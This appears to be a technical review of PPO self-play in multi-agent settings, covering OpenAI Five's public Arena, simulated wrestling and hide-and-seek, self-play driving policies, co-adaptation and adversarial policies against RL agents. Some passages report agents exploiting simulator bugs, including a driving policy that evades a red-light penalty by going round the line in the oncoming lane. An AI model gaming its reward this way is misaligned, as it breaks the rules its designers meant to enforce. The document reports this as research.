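1. The players avoided group fights and pushed along one path at a time.
2. They killed the agent's creeps before these could reach their base. Buildings are much harder to destroy when no enemy creeps are near, so this blunted the agent's own attacks.
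3. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and get away.
4. They bought items that damage buildings and quickly destroyed the main building once it was exposed, because the agent was slow to defend it.

Luck does not plausibly explain these consecutive wins. GamesBeat gives an average win rate of 24% for the teams that won at least once. A team with that chance in every game would win ten in a row less than once in a million attempts. The agent therefore had a weakness that at least one team could exploit repeatedly.

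Few other teams beat OpenAI Five more than once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams won three games in a row, but this doesn't fit the official totals. If 29 teams won 42 games, only 13 were repeat wins, and the top team had nine of those. With the remaining four, at most two other teams could have won three games each. At least 24 of the 29 teams won just once.

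The plan for beating OpenAI Five may have been hard to carry out. The 115 players who beat it were very strong, with an average rating of 6,500, while most Dota 2 players are rated below 3,000. But teams played only 2.3 games each on average, so many had little chance to copy a successful plan or repeat their own.

The results weakly suggest that people were improving. Only three teams won any of the first 1,000 games, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. If each had won once, the human win rate was 0.3% in those games and 0.6% in the rest. However, stronger teams may have joined later, and three wins are too few to measure a trend.

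Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written game programs. The Arena results support this, since players found nothing as simple as luring creeps, even with about seven times as many games as at the 2017 event. But a skilled team with the right plan can still beat such an agent repeatedly.

### The dispute over restrictions

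Many players objected that OpenAI Five had not beaten anyone at the full game. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes. One player in the Reddit discussion calculated that this pool allowed only 0.0037% of the possible teams of five (6,188 of about 167.5 million). That figure exaggerates the gap, because many of those teams would play in similar ways. Which heroes were excluded matters more. A commenter in gwern's forum thread pointed out that the pool lacked the highly mobile heroes who are best at split-pushing. The restriction therefore weakened the strategy that worked best in the Arena.

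OpenAI's researchers replied that more heroes would mostly require more training and engineering. When they tried up to 25 heroes, play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players but not professional level. gwern added that sceptics had been just as sure that success at the one-against-one game would not carry over to teams of five. This is a good reason not to call the full game impossible, but it doesn't show how reliable an agent with 117 heroes would be. The same goes for the banned items, which OpenAI left out to avoid the engineering work.

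The small pool may have handicapped the professionals as well. They had spent years on the full game and had no prize money to gain from practising the reduced version, while OpenAI Five had trained almost entirely on that version. N0tail, a member of OG, said after the match that his team would win at least one game out of five and would win very reliably if it could play 50, but nobody tested this prediction.

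Another complaint was that OpenAI Five read game data directly, so it could follow every visible part of the map at once. But it lacked some information that people have. For instance, it had trouble with the shape of Fissure, a spell that creates a temporary wall. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes a hero standing still in the August 2018 benchmark after a Fissure blocked its path. Berner and colleagues record that the team removed some "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, but don't explain what they were. These observations cast some doubt on the benchmark and the win against Team Secret, but not on the later matches.

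The agent's reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds and ranged from 167 to 267. That average is fairly close to the time people take in simple laboratory tests, about 250 milliseconds, though people probably take longer during a game. nadipity acknowledged that surprise slows people but not the agent, so the agent gained most when an enemy appeared unexpectedly. When both sides were waiting for the same event, such as the appearance of a bonus, the human almost always got there first.

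Players also complained that the agent could calculate exactly how much damage a combination of spells would do, and that its five heroes attacked the same target in perfect coordination. These are serious objections to any claim that OpenAI Five understood strategy better than professionals, because it may have won fights through precision alone. They matter less to the question of reliability, because an agent that wins through precision still wins unless its opponents can avoid the situations in which precision helps, as they could by split-pushing.

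The scripts for buying items gave the agent human knowledge that it had not learned, but they could not adapt to an opponent. Brockman called the scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but said the agent could still learn to handle invisibility. The team had tried letting the network learn which items to keep ready. The network did no better than the script, and the team removed the feature before the OG match while trying to fix unstable training.

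### What nobody tried

OpenAI Five could consistently beat professional teams at the restricted game, and nearly everyone who played it for the first time lost. These results don't show how it would have done against people who had months to study it, because OG played it only twice and the public had access for just over three days. The Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues later had a longer test, playing more than 250 games against one top-rated opponent.

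On Reddit, nadipity explained that the team was not aiming for an exactly even contest, because each side had different advantages. Humans, for example, could learn from one game to the next. This matters for any fixed policy in public use, because people can share discoveries until someone finds a plan that works, as they began to do in the Arena.

People are also slow at searching for exploits. All 7,257 games amounted to less play than OpenAI Five generated in an hour of training. A learning algorithm could have played the frozen network millions of times and kept whatever worked. This would have approximated the best response, and so the agent's exploitability, much more closely than human play did. OpenAI reported no such experiment on OpenAI Five, and it closed public access when the Arena ended.

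## Self-play among simulated bodies and simulated drivers

OpenAI Five learned a game that already had elaborate rules and strategies. Other researchers have used PPO self-play in worlds with very few rules, where most of the difficulty comes from the other agents. Early experiments involved wrestling matches and hide-and-seek. More recent ones simulate traffic, where drivers must cooperate as well as compete.

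### Competition as a curriculum

A reward for winning carries little information when the result is almost certain. If a win earns +1, a loss earns −1, and the agent wins with probability p, the variance of the reward is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 for an even match but only 0.04 if the agent wins (or loses) 99% of its games. In lopsided matches, nearly every game ends as the critic predicted, so most advantages are close to zero and PPO learns little.

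An engineer training a single robot can adjust the difficulty by hand, for instance by starting on flat ground and adding obstacles later. In self-play the opponent improves along with the agent, so matches can stay roughly even without this adjustment. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) call this a natural curriculum and argue that it can produce behaviour far more complex than the environment, as in Go, where simple rules lead to intricate strategies.

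They built four games for pairs of simulated bodies, which were either four-legged "ants" with 8 powered joints or humanoids with 17:

| Game | Aim |
|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the far side before the opponent, who is running the other way |
| You Shall Not Pass | One agent runs for the goal, and the other blocks it without falling over |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring |
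| Kick and Defend | One agent takes a penalty kick, and the other keeps goal |

A win was usually worth 1,000 points and a loss −1,000. The games were not strictly zero-sum, because both Sumo wrestlers lost 1,000 points if they drew. This penalty gave them a reason to attack.

Each agent had its own optimiser, and there was no centralised critic. The team used large batches of 409,600 samples to reduce noise. PPO went through each batch three or six times in minibatches of 5,120 samples, making 240 or 480 updates per batch, with a clip range of 0.2. Yu, Velu and colleagues later found that cooperative teams did best on hard tasks with only five or ten updates per batch. The competing agents here still learned with many more updates, perhaps because each batch was so large.

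A body that cannot stand will almost never win by accident, so at first the result of the match is useless as a reward. The agents therefore began with an extra reward for basic movement, such as standing up and approaching the goal. At step t, an agent received

rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)Rₜ,

where sₜ is the movement reward and Rₜ is the result of the match, which is zero until the last step. The weight αₜ fell steadily to zero over roughly the first 10–15% of training. When it was 0.5, for example, a win added 500 points. For the rest of training, only the result counted. The agents still learned to duck, tackle and fool their opponents, although the movement reward had no terms for these skills.

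Self-play doesn't guarantee even matches if the two sides learn separately. When Bansal and colleagues trained each agent against the latest version of the other, one got ahead early and the other could not recover. Training against randomly chosen older versions worked much better, probably because the weaker agent still met opponents it could sometimes beat. They show this comparison for ants in Run to Goal.

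The Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues later did well without training against old opponents, but a single network played both sides, so neither side could fall behind. Training against old opponents also gives only limited protection against new ones, since other researchers trained adversaries that reliably beat the agents from the 2017 study.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had teams of one to three hiders play hide-and-seek against one to three seekers in a simulated space with boxes and ramps that the agents could move and lock in place. At each step, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team was rewarded for using objects. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of a game,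 which gave the hiders time to prepare.

The team trained the agents with PPO and GAE. Each agent acted on what it could see and remember, while a centralised critic received the full state of the game, the arrangement now known as MAPPO. New strategies appeared in this order:

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
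| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps far away before hiding |
| About 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters |
| Later | Hiders lock the boxes as well |

Each new strategy made the other team's previous best reply inadequate, so that team had to find a new one. Bansal and colleagues had described the same curriculum, but with physical skill instead of tool use. A standard run, with batches of 64,000 samples, took about 132 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach the stage at which hiders lock the ramps away. Runs with batches of 16,000 or fewer never reached that stage.

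The researchers had not expected the seekers to ride on boxes. An agent could propel itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grip the box and move it along. In other versions of the game, hiders pushed ramps out through the walls and seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air. Competition is an effective way to find errors in a simulator, because a team that finds one can use it to win until the other team finds a counter.

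To test whether the agents had learned anything general, the team retrained them on five new tasks that involved memory or moving objects. On three of the tasks, they did slightly better than both agents trained from scratch and agents that had first learned to seek out new situations. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents on a counting task, and learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than the agents trained from scratch. Most of the skill behind their sophisticated play, developed over hundreds of millions of games, did not carry over to the new tasks.

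### Why driving is different

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that much of the success of self-play has come in variants of zero-sum games. Driving, however, is probably general-sum, because each driver wants to reach a different place and a collision is bad for everyone involved.

Suppose two cars reach a junction together. The one that goes first gets a reward of 1 and the one that waits gets 0.9, but both get −1 if they collide and 0 if neither moves. There are two stable outcomes, one for each order in which the cars can go. It matters which one self-play finds, because a driver trained among copies of itself can learn a rule that works with them, such as "the faster car goes first", and then crash into someone who obeys the road signs. In a two-player zero-sum game it wouldn't matter, because every equilibrium policy guarantees the same result.

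### Gigaflow

In the largest test of self-play for driving, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow and used PPO to train a driving policy in it without any recordings of human drivers.

One network of six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Its inputs include the size and handling of the road user it is controlling, and the weights in that road user's reward. The reward has terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying signals and driving smoothly. The program draws the weights at random for each agent, so some agents drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few may drive against the traffic. The inputs don't include the other agents' weights, so an agent can't rely on the others to behave well.

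Most driving is uneventful, and the critic soon learns to predict its outcome almost perfectly. The advantages are then close to zero, and updating on them achieves very little. Before each PPO update, Gigaflow therefore discards up to 80% of the samples, those with the smallest absolute advantages. This concentrates computation on moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than usual.

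The simulator runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers more than a trillion steps and 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, and takes just under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimates a cost of less than $5 per million km, so the full run would cost under $8,000.

Some skills appeared only after much more training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the agents left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, those in the left-hand lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion all the agents got through reliably.

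The trained policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, without training on data from any of them. On Waymax, which starts from recorded traffic scenes, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, or only 0.4%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who were judging their own system, reviewed these collisions and considered only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In the others, a rule-based car had made the crash unavoidable, or the scenario had begun with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian.

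### Three million kilometres without an incident

The trained agents drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco.

The long test shows that this policy can run a simulated city for a very long time almost without accidents, which the team presents as a first for traffic simulation. It does not show that the policy is safer than a person. For this test, the team reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' movement and let the agents choose actions more often. It also set every road user's reward weights to put safety first, so each agent was driving among careful copies of itself. The average speed was about 20 km/h (3 million km in 17.5 years), which is typical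 of slow city traffic, while the national figure for people includes motorways. The Waymax result is better evidence of how the policy handles other drivers, but its scenarios last only seconds.

At such low accident rates, rare simulator bugs caused a large share of the remaining incidents, so the team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of their failures and fixed the simulator. In some cases a car had "left the road" through a gap in the map less than a millimetre wide.

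Gigaflow's agents receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles as numbers rather than camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to images. Reinforcement learning directly from pixels would need too much experience, so the paper uses a version of DAgger, in which a network learns to copy a teacher's actions in situations the network itself gets into.

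### An attempt to repeat the result

Researchers in Tartu, Estonia, want to put a self-play policy into a real car. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's general approach, using PPO and randomised rewards, but trained on a detailed map of Tartu in the open simulator PufferDrive. One of their two networks summarised the nearby objects and had a memory, while the other was a transformer that used only the current observation.

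Both did far worse than Gigaflow on three sets of routes in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for breaking rules:

| Routes | Network with memory | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

This was only an approximate replication. The networks had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow's, and they trained on 630 and 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. Gigaflow also trained on variants of CARLA's own maps. The low scores therefore don't cast much doubt on the original result, but the team's close study of the failures shows what self-play can leave out.

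The transformer's collision rate with vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA was broadly similar to Gigaflow's. The transformer lost most of its points by breaking rules and failing to finish routes. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 of its red-light violations and attributed about 84% to the two simulators differing on when a car counts as having crossed. In the other 16%, the policy exploited a loophole in the training simulator, which represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised only cars that touched it. The policy sometimes drove around the line in the oncoming lane.

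The training reward did not penalise ignoring stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from the much more common yield signs. The team reviewed 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In another 24%, it stopped for other traffic, but before or after the sign, and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

A further experiment tested whether the policy used the signs. The team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a yield line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters. Hiding the lines from the policy changed its behaviour in only one encounter. The agents had learned to avoid each other at junctions, but they chose who went first without regard to traffic law.

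The policy also behaved inconsistently towards pedestrians. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped or passed behind them in 85% of cases and drove in front of them in the other 15%.

On some routes, the policy pulled out to overtake while another car was coming the other way, both cars braked, and neither moved again. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles.

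### Safe among their own kind

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) measure this reliance more directly with a new benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. They trained PPO drivers in self-play for 100 billion steps and tested them at intervals on 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings. In one test, the same kind of PPO policy controlled the surrounding cars. In the other, those cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula that keeps a car in its lane and adjusts its speed to the car in front.

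Drivers trained by PPO with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among copies of themselves at any stage of training. Among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), they caused collisions at about ten times the rate, and this rate did not fall steadily over the 100 billion steps of self-play. A more complex reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap between the two rates.

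The benchmark's overall scores, out of 100, are less clear. A run scores zero if the driver causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The table compares the PPO driver with PDM, a hand-written planner, and SMART, a network trained to imitate people:

| Driver | PPO traffic | IDM traffic | Recorded human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
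| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |

All three drivers do better in PPO traffic than in IDM traffic, including the two that never trained with PPO drivers, so PPO traffic must be easier to drive in, perhaps because the other cars are good at getting out of the way. The PPO driver loses 22% of its score when it moves to IDM traffic, compared with 17% for each of the others, so only a small part of its loss is specific to self-play. The tenfold difference in collisions is stronger evidence of overfitting, although easier traffic may explain some of that difference too.

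Even in unfamiliar traffic, the PPO driver had the highest score of the three on these difficult scenes. On 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, which were mostly routine, PDM scored 63.7 in IDM traffic and the PPO driver 58.8. Distelzweig and colleagues combined the two, using PDM by default and PPO's best-rated actions whenever PDM found no acceptable manoeuvre. This raised the scores in IDM traffic to 48.5 on the difficult scenes and 65.8 on the random ones.

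Gigaflow also drove among IDM cars on Waymax, yet it had very few collisions. It had trained for ten times as many steps and with a much wider range of drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues credit the randomised rewards, but they report no direct comparison of collision rates with and without them.

### Randomising the other drivers

Randomised rewards are meant to stop the drivers from developing habits that work only with each other. If some of the other cars aren't penalised for collisions, a driver that expects everyone to give way will soon be hit.

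The Tartu experiment confirms that randomising rewards produces reckless drivers. The program drew each agent's collision penalty uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so about 19% of pairs should include at least one agent with a penalty below 0.1, yet such agents were involved in 49% of collisions late in training. But the Tartu policies still relied too much on other cars, so randomised rewards alone are not enough, at least for small networks with less training.

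The method also has drawbacks. Engineers must still choose a range of weights for each reward term, though they no longer have to find the best one, and a policy needs a lot of experience to learn many driving styles.

At the company Applied Intuition, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) added variety to the training scenes in *TerraZero* with rule-based traffic, roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. Their policy uses no human demonstrations, and they report that it is the first fully learned policy to lead both a standard planning benchmark and a harder one built around interactions with other road users.

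*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians different physics and rewards, whereas in Gigaflow even pedestrians move according to the equations for a bicycle. On the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC), which measures realism by how closely simulated movements match recorded ones, SHRED scored 0.631, compared with 0.619 for Gigaflow and 0.604 for a version of SHRED with the same physics and rewards for everyone. Distelzweig and colleagues found that real recordings scored 0.80 and random actions 0.41 on a later version of the test, so the improvement over Gigaflow is small. Training SHRED took 32 data-centre graphics processors.

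### Anchoring to human driving

Variety can prepare a driver for many habits, but it doesn't show which ones people actually have. The other approach is to add some human data. The program first trains an *anchor*, a policy that imitates recorded drivers. It then runs PPO self-play with a penalty for differing from the anchor:

loss = PPO loss + β KL(anchor, policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This resembles the pull towards a magnet in magnetic mirror descent, but with human driving in place of random play.

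A small example suggests why a weak pull might be enough. Two cars meet on a narrow road, and each swerves left or right. Both earn 1 if they choose the same side and 0 if they don't. Let p be the probability that the policy swerves right. Against a copy of itself, the slope of an agent's expected reward towards swerving right is 2p − 1. This is zero at p = 0.5, so an untrained policy could drift either way. Now add an anchor that swerves right 90% of the time, with a penalty of weight β. At p = 0.5, the penalty adds a slope of 1.6β towards the right, so any positive β is enough to move the policy that way. If the drivers had already settled on the left, with p = 0.1, the reward would favour the left until p passed 0.5, and β would have to exceed about 0.14 to move the policy past that point. An anchor can therefore be most effective if it is present from the start of training.

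An early version of this idea was human-regularised PPO (HR-PPO), from 2024. According to Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, a slow simulator limited HR-PPO to 140 million steps in five days of training, in 200 traffic scenes.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger anchor than HR-PPO, whose anchor receives only what a single driver can see. SPACeR's anchor is a large pretrained model that receives the whole scene and gives separate action probabilities for every car at every step. On WOSAC, plain PPO scored 0.710 for realism, HR-PPO 0.716 and SPACeR 0.741. The best imitation model scored 0.766, but it had about 50 times as many parameters as the SPACeR policy and ran at about a tenth of the speed.

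SPACeR also rewards actions that the anchor considers likely, but ablation tests showed that this matters little. Realism was 0.70 with only the rewards for reaching goals and avoiding accidents. Adding the KL penalty to a goal reward gave 0.73, while adding the reward for likely actions instead gave 0.69. Always choosing the most likely action makes traffic too uniform, whereas the KL penalty preserves the variety of human driving. The method's main requirements are a model trained on a large set of recordings and one to two days of training for a run of one billion steps.

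Cornelisse and colleagues then asked how little human data would do. They trained a small anchor on between ten minutes and 30 hours of recorded driving and ran self-play for 20 billion steps, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The reward was simply +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The table shows the results on 10,000 new scenes. In the first two columns of figures, the other road users replay recorded human movements, and in the last they are copies of the policy:

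| Human data | At-fault collisions | Off-road | Collisions in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| 52 days, imitation only | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data made little further difference. The collisions also became less severe. The share with a change of speed above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Realism on WOSAC rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. HR-PPO gained much less in the SPACeR comparison. This suggests that HR-PPO needed more self-play rather than a better anchor, although the two studies used different simulators and settings.

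The anchor also made cars leave the road about twice as often and lengthened the average trip from 38 steps to 64. The longer trips are partly an improvement, because the unanchored policy drove much faster than people do. On the 200 hardest scenes, the anchored policies still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases.

Wu and colleagues object that anchoring a policy to recorded driving, which is mostly routine, limits its exploration. So far this constraint seems weak. The anchored policies of Cornelisse and colleagues drove much better than their anchors, and SPACeR reached a realism score of 0.732 with a small anchor that scored only 0.636.

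A more serious limitation is that recorded drivers can't react. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained a policy among recorded drivers, it caused collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with recorded traffic, fewer than any of the anchored policies. Among copies of itself, the rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Simulated drivers can therefore overfit to human recordings as well as to copies of themselves, and a low collision rate among recordings is weak evidence of how a policy would perform among real people, who react to the cars around them.

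## Policies that overfit to their training opponents

Simulated drivers trained among copies of themselves can learn to rely on those copies giving way. Opponents can similarly become specialised to each other, and this does not show up in the usual training records.

Two agents that learn by playing each other adjust to each other's habits, which researchers call *co-adaptation*. Some of what they learn, such as how to move and score, helps against anyone, but the rest helps only against that one opponent. If agent A always attacks on the left, agent B learns to guard the left and gets no practice guarding the right. PPO may make this worse because it discards old games. If A used to attack on the right but has stopped, B's new batches contain no such attacks. Updates that improve B's defence on the left can then erase what it had learned about the right, because both defences use the same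 weights.

Matches between the two agents can't show that they have lost general skill, because the matches stay even if both lose it at the same pace. A 50% win rate shows only that the agents are equally good against each other, and two random players would have the same rate as two champions.

### Territory Paint Wars

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports a collapse of this kind in a small game. Two agents, Pink and Green, move around a 10 × 10 grid and claim each tile they step on. Instead of moving, an agent can lock the tile it occupies so that its opponent can never take it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. Each agent has its own network, and PPO trains both at once.

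The first version of Pink won only 26.8% of its games against a player that acted at random, even after 84,000 training games. Singh traced this to five mistakes in the program. One mistake was giving a reward bonus for every locked tile at every step instead of once per lock. Five locks at step 50 gave Pink 50 points over the rest of the game, while winning gave it nothing.

With the mistakes fixed, Pink beat the random player in 73.5% of games after 8,000 training games, but in only 21.6% after 12,000. Pink's win rate against Green stayed close to 50% throughout, so the self-play results did not show the decline.

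To remedy this, Singh replaced Green with the random player in 20% of training games. After 12,000 games, Pink beat the random player 77.1% of the time on average across ten runs, with individual runs ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%.

The evidence for the collapse is a single run, although even the worst of the ten later runs did far better. A more serious limitation is that the random player was both a training opponent and the test opponent, so the 77.1% does not show how Pink would do against an unfamiliar opponent. A random player is also so weak that a competent agent should beat it nearly every time.

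Singh also removed the other fixes one at a time, with one run each. Without GAE, Pink won 9.6% of games against the random player, and it won 12.6% when its observations were not on a common scale. Both runs kept the random player in a fifth of the training games, so mixing in an outside opponent was not enough by itself. At one point in the run with unscaled observations, Pink was winning 97–100% of its recent training games, so a weak policy's self-play record can look excellent, not just even. Without the reward for winning, Pink still won 87.1% of games against the random player, presumably because the rewards for tiles and locks were a good enough guide.

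Singh's explanation for why GAE matters is doubtful. Singh argues that early moves get almost no credit without GAE, because with γ = 0.99 a reward 249 steps away counts for only 8% as much as an immediate one. But GAE discounts distant rewards by the same γ. A more likely reason is that estimates based on the full return are noisier.

### Had the pair reached an equilibrium?

Singh describes the collapsed agents as a Nash equilibrium between two narrowly specialised policies. If the aim is to win, the results rule this out, because the game is symmetrical and an equilibrium policy in a symmetrical zero-sum game wins at least half its games on average against any opponent, counting draws as half a win.

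To see why, suppose that player 1 wins less than half of its games at an equilibrium. Player 1 could copy player 2's policy and win exactly half, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. The same argument applies to player 2, so each must win exactly half. If some other policy won more than half against player 1, player 2 could gain by switching to it, which again contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

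Fewer than 2% of games end in a draw, so the random player must have won about 76% or more of its games against the collapsed Pink. Green was winning about half, so it could have won far more often by acting at random.

But the training reward was not zero-sum. An agent earned 0.5 points for each new lock without directly reducing its opponent's reward, so a policy could earn a high reward and still lose. The pair might have been at an equilibrium of the game defined by that reward, but Singh did not test whether either agent could have earned more by changing its policy. The agents may equally have been at one stage of a cycle, as in matching pennies.

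### Winning without standing up

A random player exposes only crude weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to find subtler ones. The victims were the simulated wrestlers, runners and footballers of Bansal and colleagues, which had been trained through self-play against past versions of their opponents.

The team froze each victim and trained an *adversary* against it with PPO. Freezing the victim gave the adversary an ordinary single-agent problem, the kind that suits PPO best. The adversary could not read or alter the victim's network and was rewarded only for the match result. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the at least 680 million steps each victim had trained for.

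In You Shall Not Pass, the game between a runner and a blocker, the adversary won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner then fell over without touching it.

Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversary's wins. The team then hid the adversary by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a constant, typical value. The blinded runner won 99% of games. The adversary had therefore been winning through its effect on the runner's observations, not by getting in the way.

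| Runner | Games won by normal blocker | Games won by adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 86% |
| Blinded | 78% | 1% |

These results form a cycle. The adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner narrowly beats the normal blocker, the normal blocker beats the blinded runner, and the blinded runner beats the adversary. The policies therefore have no consistent order of strength, even though a contest of running and blocking looks transitive, since good human players reliably beat poor ones. The TrueSkill ratings used for OpenAI Five can't represent such a cycle.

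The attack was less successful in some games. A Sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of matches, less than the best normal opponents did. It also did poorly against four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of what it observes. The victim observes 24 numbers for a humanoid opponent's joint positions and only 15 for a four-legged opponent's. However, the two bodies also differ in how easily they fall over, which could also explain the result.

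### Retraining the victim

An obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this problem, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, about ten percentage points more than before any retraining.

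The team then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first adversary had. They lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first could win without touching it. Gleave and colleagues found this encouraging, because retraining seemed to have removed one type of weakness and forced the adversary to find another. They proposed training against a growing and varied set of opponents.

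In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained an agent against a population of opponents instead of a single one, to make it harder to exploit. The opponents differed only in their random starting weights, and each trained for as many steps as the agent.

In Laser Tag, two players chase each other around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Agents trained by ordinary self-play for 25 million steps lost to new adversaries that had trained for fewer than 15 million on average. When agents were trained with a population of 80, adversaries needed almost twice as many steps to get ahead, a modest improvement for 81 times as much training. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat these agents too, while those facing the ordinary agents became less successful, so by the end population training no longer looked better.

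The results were more encouraging in Simple Push, where one agent tries to keep another away from a target. Training against two opponents made the agent much harder to attack, and adding more helped little. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and Simple Push has only a few.

At first, the researchers could not find a successful adversary in Simple Push. They then let the players send each other one of 50 symbols, which had no effect on the game. Adversaries then succeeded, even though an ideal player would ignore an opponent's messages. An irrelevant input can therefore create a weakness, much as the runner's view of its opponent did.

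Later studies disagree about how well simple retraining works. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, built stronger adversaries using a network that imitates the victim and predicts its moves. They report that victims retrained against these adversaries became much more resilient to adversaries from other methods. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, found that retraining gave poor protection in a setting with several adversarial agents. PATROL, a more elaborate defence, worked in the setting it was designed for, a zero-sum game with one victim and one adversary. Resisting existing adversaries is also an easier test than resisting a new one trained against the improved victim, and the retrained runners failed the harder test.

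### Exploiters in Street Fighter

Researchers can use the same kind of attack to compare training methods. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used PPO to train agents for the fighting game Street Fighter II. Both players controlled the same character, Ryu, and saw only the screen. Trained against fixed opponents, a single policy learned to beat each of the game's built-in characters in nearly every fight.

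For the two-player game, the team started from a policy that could play against the hardest built-in Ryu and continued its training in five ways. In independent PPO, each player trained against the other's latest policy. The two-timescale version did the same, but one player learned much more slowly. Fictitious self-play drew opponents evenly from all past versions. The other two methods were a double-oracle method (PSRO) and a league that included agents trained specifically to beat the others.

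The team then froze the best agent from each method and trained a fresh PPO opponent, called an *exploiter*, until it stopped improving. An unexploitable policy would hold the exploiter to about half the games. The table gives separate results for agents playing on the left and right of the screen, and averages the exploiters' win rates over three runs:

| Method | Training steps (left) | Elo rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
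|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent PPO | 46 million | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale PPO | 51 million | 1,080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 million | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% / 95% |
| Double oracle | 176 million | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 million | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% / 94% |

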